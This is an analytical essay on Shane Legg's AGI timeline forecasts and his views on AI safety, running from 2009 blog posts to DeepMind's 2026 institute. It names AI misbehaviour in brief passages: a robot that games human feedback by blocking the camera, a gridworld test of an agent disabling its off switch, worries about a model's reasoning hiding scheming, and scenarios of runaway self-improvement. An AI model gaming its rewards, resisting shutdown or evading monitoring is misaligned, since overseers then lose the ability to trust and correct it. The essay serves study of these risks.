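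A survey from the same year shows how much difference this could make. Baum and colleagues questioned 21 attendees of AGI-09, a 2009 conference for people working towards AGI. AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey* (2014) gives their median answers as a 10% chance of a machine passing the Turing test by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Interpolating between those points puts roughly 35% of the probability inside Legg's range. If Legg had given his own view and the conference's equal weight, his 90% would have dropped to about 62%.

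The survey's target was probably easier than Legg's, too. AI Impacts infers that the researchers meant a test of normal social conversation, which would not necessarily require every human ability. People at such a conference were also likely to be more optimistic than most. Even so, their date for a 50% chance was about twelve years later than the one Legg gave in 2011. When they imagined an extra $100 billion of funding, they moved their dates by only a few years.

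Outside that circle the dates were later still. The median date for AI functionally equivalent to the human brain was 2085 in a survey of 26 contributors to a volume on converging technologies, backed by the US National Science Foundation. AI Impacts' *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, a correction to a study of published predictions, shows the same pattern, with about 54% of predictions by AGI researchers falling between 10 and 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Legg's date of 2028 was 19 years ahead when he published it, which was ordinary for an AGI researcher, though his certainty was unusual.

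Legg replied that few people followed all the relevant fields, which at least gave a reason to discount the others' views. But that reason doesn't apply well to the AGI-09 attendees, because most of them worked on AI and all had thought about AGI before.

Expert opinion has since moved a long way towards Legg's date. Legg told TIME in 2023 that the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio "thought I was pretty crazy". That year, both began predicting human-level AI within five to 20 years. In October 2023, Stein-Perlman, Salvatier and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, 13 years sooner than in a survey the year before. This is a higher bar than Legg's, so the remaining gap between their date and his overstates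 the disagreement. A shift of 13 years in one year also supports Shulman's point, because it shows how unstable expert forecasts in this field were.

### The predictions that have come due

Some of Legg's smaller predictions can already be tested. He predicted that supercomputers would reach 10^18 operations per second by the end of 2020, which was close for an eleven-year forecast but a little early on the LINPACK measure. Japan's Fugaku, the fastest machine at the end of 2020, reached about 0.44 × 10^18. In 2022, Frontier, at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first to pass 10^18. The record grew about 250-fold between late 2009 and the end of 2020, while Legg's figure required about 570-fold growth.

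LINPACK has also become a poor guide to the computing available for AI. It uses 64-bit arithmetic, while developers train neural networks with 16 bits or fewer. A modern AI chip can do roughly 10^15 of these lower-precision operations per second, so 100,000 chips have a theoretical peak of 10^20, the level Legg expected before 2030. The largest AI data centres already hold more chips than that. His conclusion that hardware would not be the obstacle looks better on this measure than on his own, though AI companies' heavy spending on chips suggests that computing power has remained a constraint.

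In his December 2011 post, Legg also expected "an impressive proto-AGI within the next 8 years", meaning by the end of 2019. It would have basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned rather than programmed, and would solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By 2019 researchers had built systems that learned each of these abilities, but apparently nobody had combined them all in one system.

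In 2022, DeepMind's Gato came closest to the system Legg had predicted. It used the same network weights to play Atari games, caption images, hold a simple conversation and stack blocks with a robot arm. It did not process sound, and it learned mainly by imitating recorded examples, with limited success on unfamiliar tasks. Legg's date was about three years too early if Gato counts, and somewhat more if it doesn't. He correctly predicted a learned system of this general kind when most AI programs did only one thing.

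The June 2011 interviewer also asked for a milestone that would indicate human-level AI was within five years. Legg called the question difficult and answered that "we'll be getting close" when a machine could learn a very wide range of games from raw perception and transfer its understanding from one to another. DeepMind's Atari program partly met the first condition but not the second, because the researchers trained it afresh for each game. Gato played many games with the same weights, but it learned by copying expert play rather than by discovering how to win.

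A closer test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which an AI must work out the goal and the rules without instructions in words. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the standard setup and 99.9% with a setup that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. Doing well in an unfamiliar environment requires some transfer from earlier learning, but the environments are simple grids and cover much less than the "really wide range" Legg described. The milestone has been at least partly met, about a year after the date he considered most likely for human-level AI itself.

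### Whether "minimal AGI" is the same target

In Google DeepMind's *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), a podcast interview with the mathematician Hannah Fry, Legg divided AGI into stages. He defined minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do at least the kinds of cognitive tasks that people typically can. Full AGI could do everything human minds can achieve, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies. He again gave minimal AGI a 50% chance by 2028, and he expected full AGI within a decade.

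He also proposed a two-phase test for minimal AGI. The system must first match typical human performance on a large collection of tasks, perhaps thousands, and a single failure rules it out. A team then spends a month or more looking for any cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't, and may examine the system's inner workings. If the team finds none, Legg would accept the system as an AGI for practical purposes.

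Existing systems did not qualify in December 2025. They spoke far more languages than any person, but Legg said they were poor at learning new skills over an extended period, the way a person does in a new job. They also struggled with some visual reasoning, such as telling which of two cars is bigger when one is further away, or counting the lines that meet at a point in a diagram.

Legg told Google DeepMind's interviewer that he still held to 50-50 by 2028, and that the forecast was on his blog from 2009. The 2009 post roughly supports this, giving a mean of 2028 but no 50% figure. It uses the phrase "roughly human level AGI" without defining it. In June 2011 Legg called "human level" a rather vague term, since a machine would be superhuman at some things and subhuman at others.

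If the 2009 phrase is read literally, minimal AGI is the stricter standard, because a "roughly" human-level system could fail at a few ordinary tasks and still qualify. But the phrase could also include the best that humans can do. In that case, minimal AGI is the easier standard, and the forecast has survived partly because Legg adopted it. The first reading is more natural, because people rarely mean exceptional ability when they say "human level", and Legg gave Patel essentially the same definition as minimal AGI in 2023, before he was using the name "minimal". Still, the original wording is too loose to show which reading is right, and the choice could shift the date by the three to six years that Legg puts between the two stages.

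Legg's unchanged estimate of 50% by 2028 was also more optimistic than his 2011 forecast would have been if he had only updated it for the passage of time. By December 2025, the early years of the 2011 curve had passed without human-level AI, so their probability has to be redistributed over the remaining years. The updated curve gives a 25% to 36% chance of human-level AI by 2028, depending on whether that year is included.

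In September 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that he personally thought "we're there". Legg told the Financial Times that this was premature, according to Constantin's *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (2026). The DeepMind Institute, which Legg directs with Hassabis and James Manyika of Google, defines AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. This definition is closer to full AGI than to minimal AGI, so it is unclear which of the two Legg meant. Hassabis expects AGI within two to three years, according to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026).

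By Legg's own account, the most likely year in his 2009 forecast passed without AGI. This counts only slightly against him, since the forecast gave a 50% chance of AGI by about the start of 2027. He joked to Patel that in 2029 someone would tell him he had been wrong, when all he had said was 50%. One outcome can't refute a 50% forecast, but the 2009 range is a firmer commitment because it gave only about a 9% chance that AGI would arrive after 2036.

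## What Legg thought the danger was and how to reduce it

If human-level AI was likely within twenty years, there was little time to make it safe. Legg had raised this problem before he came to London. His *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008) ends with the wider implications of superintelligent machines. He thought that a machine able to achieve a vast range of goals in a wide range of environments would come close to having absolute power, and that it might bring disaster or great prosperity. He argued that even a small chance of such machines in the foreseeable future justified preparing for them, because by the time their arrival seemed very likely, it would be too late to think the issues through.

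### Whether anyone could prove an AI safe

The Singularity Institute's answer was Friendly AI, the effort to design AI that stays safe for humanity however intelligent it becomes. The institute's leading researcher, Eliezer Yudkowsky, hoped for something close to a mathematical proof of safety. Legg attacked this idea in September 2006 in two blog posts, "Friendly AI is bunk" and "Unprovability of friendly AI".

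Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, cite both posts to support the point that friendliness is hard to define formally. A proof of friendliness needs an exact definition of it, and moral philosophers have long struggled to formalise human morality. They add that the proof might need a formal description of the physical world and major advances in mathematics.

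Legg also sketched an argument that nobody could prove that a powerful AI is friendly. *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, a 2016 blog post, is also pessimistic but says his sketch "wasn't solid".

A related theorem in Legg's (2006) *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* does hold. It concerns programs that learn to predict the next digit of a sequence. For any such predictor, one can write an only slightly longer program that runs the predictor and always outputs a different digit from the one it predicts. A predictor that can learn every sequence up to some level of complexity must therefore be about that complex itself.

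Suppose mathematicians could prove, for any level, that some particular predictor had this ability. A short program could then search through all possible proofs until it found such a proof, and that program would be a short description of the predictor. This is a contradiction, because the predictor is too complex to have a short description. So beyond a certain level, powerful predictors exist but nobody can prove that they are powerful.

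The theorem doesn't rule out a proof of safety. A reader of the 2016 post pointed out that researchers could leave an AI's power unproved and try to show that if it is powerful, it is also safe. They could also choose a design that makes the proof easier. The difficulty of defining "safe" is a better argument against the programme than the theorem.

### The Halloween scenario

Legg ended his talk at Birkbeck College on 31 October 2009 with a slide about the early 2020s, which he called "the Halloween Scenario". Wood reports its steps:

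1. Desktop computers with petaflop power (10^15 operations per second) are widely available.
2. AI researchers have powerful learning algorithms that can do what deep belief networks do.
3. Neuroscientists understand reinforcement learning in the brain fairly well.
4. Many groups are therefore working on AGI designs that resemble the brain.
5. Some get promising results and gain access to exaflop supercomputers, which are a thousand times faster than the desktops.
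6. There is still no practical theory of Friendly AI.

In Wood's account, the danger comes when someone moves an almost human-level algorithm from a desktop to a supercomputer. Superintelligence might then appear suddenly, with unpredictable results.

The first premise was roughly right. By 2022 a top consumer graphics card could do several hundred trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, though only about one trillion with 64-bit numbers. The second was right about the power of learning algorithms, although deep belief networks had fallen out of use. Legg had based the third on what neuroscientists told him. Their basic account survived, but in the early 2020s neuroscientists still disagreed about exactly what dopamine signals.

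Many groups were indeed trying to build AGI by then, but the transformer, the type of neural network behind most of their systems, owes little to the anatomy of the brain. The leading companies also had exaflop machines, at least for low-precision arithmetic. But they needed large clusters of chips just to train their models, so they never reached the most frightening step in the scenario, where a group has an almost human-level algorithm on a desktop and can suddenly run it a thousand times faster.

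The last premise still held after the date Legg had given. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah and colleagues, 2025), which Legg co-wrote, presents a research programme with many open problems rather than a finished theory. According to Constantin, the essay that launched the DeepMind Institute in September 2026 still listed the possible loss of control over self-improving systems as a concern.

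Wood saw two possible responses to the scenario. One was to move researchers from AGI to Friendly AI, which would be hard because they worked independently in many countries. The other was to hope that AGI would take longer, which he called reckless. One of his readers suspected that Friendly AI would be possible only after people understood AGI, which the reader described as "possibly too late".

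### One safe design or several teams

Legg had published his own plan that August in a blog post called "Funding safe AGI". His impression was that the Singularity Institute thought AGI so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated project, aimed at a provably correct system, could produce anything safe. Legg thought "betting on one horse, and a highly constrained horse at that" would almost certainly fail.

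He suggested a parent organisation that would work like a venture capital firm. It would fund several promising teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones with new ideas. General work on safety would continue in the background. When one team began to make serious progress, the focus would shift to making its design as safe as possible.

A 2008 comment, probably by Legg since a reply addresses him by name, gives two reasons for putting safety second. People who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. They were also unlikely to finish before someone else built the first powerful AGI.

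The comment responded to *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which argued for the opposite order. Yudkowsky had once made careful arguments for his own AI plans, which he now believed would have ended in disaster if they had worked. He concluded that he should have refused to go on until he knew that it was safe. He thought being more careful than one's rivals was not enough, because the best available project could still kill everyone. The reply to Legg similarly argued that there is no use in being the first to build an AGI that nobody knows to be safe.

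Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, could not find a clear statement of the institute's full argument, so he put one together in his own words:

- A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
- Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values might soon lose its respect for them.
- An AGI that reached a certain level could probably improve itself so fast that people could not stop it, which is called a hard takeoff.
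- A hard takeoff would probably end badly unless it began from a provably Friendly design.

Goertzel found the first premise plausible and doubted the others. He thought human values were fairly robust and a hard takeoff was very unlikely until an AGI had obviously reached the level of a highly intelligent person. He wanted to build simple systems first, such as artificial toddlers, and study their ethics by experiment. The first premise is weaker than it looks, since developers don't pick minds at random.

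Yudkowsky had a more specific reason for wanting something close to proof. A self-improving AI might rewrite itself a great many times, and small risks add up. If each rewrite had an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, the chance of at least one corruption in a million rewrites would be

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 63%

After five million rewrites it would be over 99%. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, this is a good argument against relying on a method that is only safe most of the time. But a proof doesn't guarantee safety either. *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan* argues that the proof might be wrong, and that any working AGI would have to differ greatly from its mathematical ideal.

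Legg's plan depended on having enough time between serious progress and a dangerous machine. Researchers could experiment on a real design and correct it if they had several years, but they would have little chance in several weeks, especially if the team had chosen its design for speed. Legg's safety work would probably come too late if superintelligence appeared suddenly, a scenario he was warning audiences might happen just two months after he published the plan.

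The history of language models partly supports the plan. The models improved over several years, and researchers developed many practical safety methods by experimenting on them. But the central problems remained unsolved long after their progress was obvious, so the background work would have needed to be much more than a small side effort.

The other weakness was competition. Dropping teams that made slow progress would have rewarded speed, and the parent organisation would have had no power over outsiders. DeepMind helped to create one such rival, OpenAI. At the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, Mallaby described how Elon Musk became interested in building AI after a conversation with Hassabis. After failing to buy DeepMind, Musk founded OpenAI with Sam Altman in 2015. Hassabis told Mallaby "this is war" when OpenAI's ChatGPT became a sensation in 2022.

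The institute also had no plan for dealing with outside competitors. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said civilisation wasn't dealing with AI friendliness on its own, and described the institute's mission as "just go do it". As Legg had warned, a single cautious project could easily lose to a careless one. His plan had the better chance of producing AGI first, but that would help only if the team that built it could then make it safe.

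### How likely Legg thought disaster was

In the June 2011 interview where he gave his 10%, 50% and 90% dates, Legg was also asked how likely badly done AI was to cause human extinction. He thought humans would probably die out eventually and that technology would likely play a part, but that this could take a million years. He put the chance of extinction within about a year of something like human-level AI at "maybe 5%, maybe 50%", and didn't think anybody had a good estimate.

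Legg gave these numbers in answer to a question that assumed the AI was badly done, so they are not his overall probability of extinction. He did not say how likely he thought that was. If the chance of bad design were even, and well-made AI carried no such risk, the overall probability would be 2.5% to 25%. The tenfold range mainly reflects how little he felt he knew.

Legg thought prolonged human suffering was quite unlikely. He thought a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of people would do it "pretty efficiently", and he did not expect anyone to design one to maximise suffering. One reader thought even extinction was unlikely, because an intelligent machine would value history and keep some humans for what they could reveal about it. This argument is speculative, and it offers reassurance only about the few humans the machine would keep.

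Legg expected the team that built a human-level AGI to scale it up first, because its members would understand how the system worked. The machine would be likely to improve itself only after that. He said that this second stage "could be very fast, could be impossible", since even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power. People would have some opportunity to study the system while they scaled it up, so his 2009 plan looks more workable under this answer than in the Halloween scenario.

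When asked whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before solving AGI, Legg replied that this was "a bit of a chicken and egg issue". He said researchers did not agree on what intelligence was, let alone how a human-level AI would work, so it was hard to say how to make one safe. He accepted that some theoretical work would be useful, but expected abstract analysis to be very shaky without a concrete understanding of AGI.

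A reader objected that understanding AGI is different from trying to build it, and that researchers could study a range of designs and verify that the range was safe before exploring within it. Legg's answer had not addressed this possibility. The approach would work only if people could learn enough about a design without building it, and developers of large neural networks often discover what a model can do only after training it.

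Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", with an engineered pathogen a close second, though he said he knew little about pathogens. He thought the problem needed much more money, but that the larger obstacle was cultural, because serious study of the risks would remain on the fringe until people expected human-level AI in their own lifetimes.

Legg feared that more awareness could also be dangerous, because by the time mainstream researchers began to worry, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race. The founding of OpenAI partly fits this prediction, since its founders feared what a for-profit company such as Google might do with AI. The race that followed ChatGPT was much more public than Legg had imagined, and the companies competed for customers as well as for safety or power.

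### Safety at DeepMind

DeepMind resembled Legg's 2009 plan in that it worked on general learning systems first and expanded its safety research as they improved. But DeepMind was a single company, while the plan involved funding competing teams. Legg's post shows what he thought a year before he co-founded DeepMind, but it doesn't show that the founders followed the plan.

The founders tried to keep some control when they sold DeepMind to Google in 2014. They reportedly obtained a ban on military uses of DeepMind's technology and an ethics board to oversee any AGI it built. Hal Hodson asks in 1843 magazine who was really in charge after the sale, and the later history suggests that it was Google. According to Walter Isaacson's 2023 biography of Musk, the safety council set up after the sale met only once, at SpaceX. Mallaby recounts Hassabis's long, unsuccessful attempts to separate DeepMind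 from Google. In February 2025 Google dropped its public pledge not to develop AI for weapons. It is unclear how much of the original agreement was Legg's idea.

In *General Purpose Learning Machines* (2015), Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman urged people to take the safety and ethics of AI very seriously. Legg also co-authored *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), a joint project of DeepMind and OpenAI. That paper addressed where the reward should come from when nobody can write down exactly what they want, a problem that the universal intelligence measure leaves aside.

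In their method, a person watches two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network learns from these choices to give each moment of behaviour a reward, r, and the agent then learns to maximise it. The network predicts the person's choice with this formula:

P(first clip preferred) = e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂))

R₁ and R₂ are the total rewards that the network gives to the two clips. If R₁ is 2 and R₂ is 1, the network predicts a 73% chance that the person will prefer the first clip. If the person picks the second, training raises the second clip's reward relative to the first's. With about 900 such comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip.

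The method teaches an agent to do what looks good to the person judging it. In one experiment, a robot meant to grasp an object learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only seemed to be holding the object. OpenAI later used a version of the method to train ChatGPT. Of the safety research Legg took part in, this work has the clearest documented influence, though he was one of six authors. The work also supports his view that people learn useful things about safety by working with real systems.

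Legg also co-wrote *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a set of small test environments. One tests whether an agent learns to disable its off switch. Two standard learning algorithms did poorly on the safety tests. Legg later became head of Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council, which deals with extreme risks from powerful AI.

The 2025 paper on technical safety has about thirty authors, so it is weak evidence of Legg's personal views, but its approach is close to the one he described in 2009. Shah and colleagues concentrate on misuse by people and on misalignment, in which an AI knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend. They propose two defences against misalignment. Developers first try to train a model with the right aims, using AI to help people judge work that is too complex for them to check alone. Because this training may fail,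 developers also monitor the model's actions and restrict what it can access.

The paper relies on "approximate continuity", the assumption that AI's abilities will not leap far ahead after a small increase in computing power or research effort. If the assumption is true, researchers can find problems in weaker systems before they build stronger ones. Legg's plan to concentrate on safety after serious progress needed the same assumption, and the Halloween scenario could happen if it is false.

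The DeepMind Institute, launched on 16 September 2026, is a forum for essays on AGI and its effects on society. Legg is its managing editor. Curi (2026), in *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI*, says it aims to make complex research accessible and show a range of views. One of its first essays, by Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan, defends reasoning transparency. Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and people can read these steps for signs of scheming or deception. According to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026), a Chinese report on the launch, Shah and Dragan were worried by a decline in this transparency in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and thought competition might weaken companies' incentive to reverse it.

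Four days before the launch, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of Legg's co-authors in 2017, had called on AI companies to slow down. Goertzel (2026) reports in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"* that Altman and Musk quickly supported the call, Hassabis supported it more cautiously, and the White House pushed back. Legg told the Financial Times that AI's capabilities must not advance faster than safety. He called the proposal to slow releases without pausing them "interesting directionally" and "worth considering", but said that people still had to discuss how to carry it out.

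His 2009 plan had called for a shift to safety at about this point, when teams were making serious progress. The parent organisation in that plan could have ordered its teams to make the shift, but in 2026 the leading teams belonged to rival companies. *Google DeepMind запускає інститут для розширення дискусії щодо загального ШІ* (Сизов, 2026) summarises Hassabis's own essay for the institute, in which he proposed an outside standards body led by the United States. It would test the most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but passing the tests could later become a legal condition of release. If the situation became serious enough, the developers might agree to slow down together.
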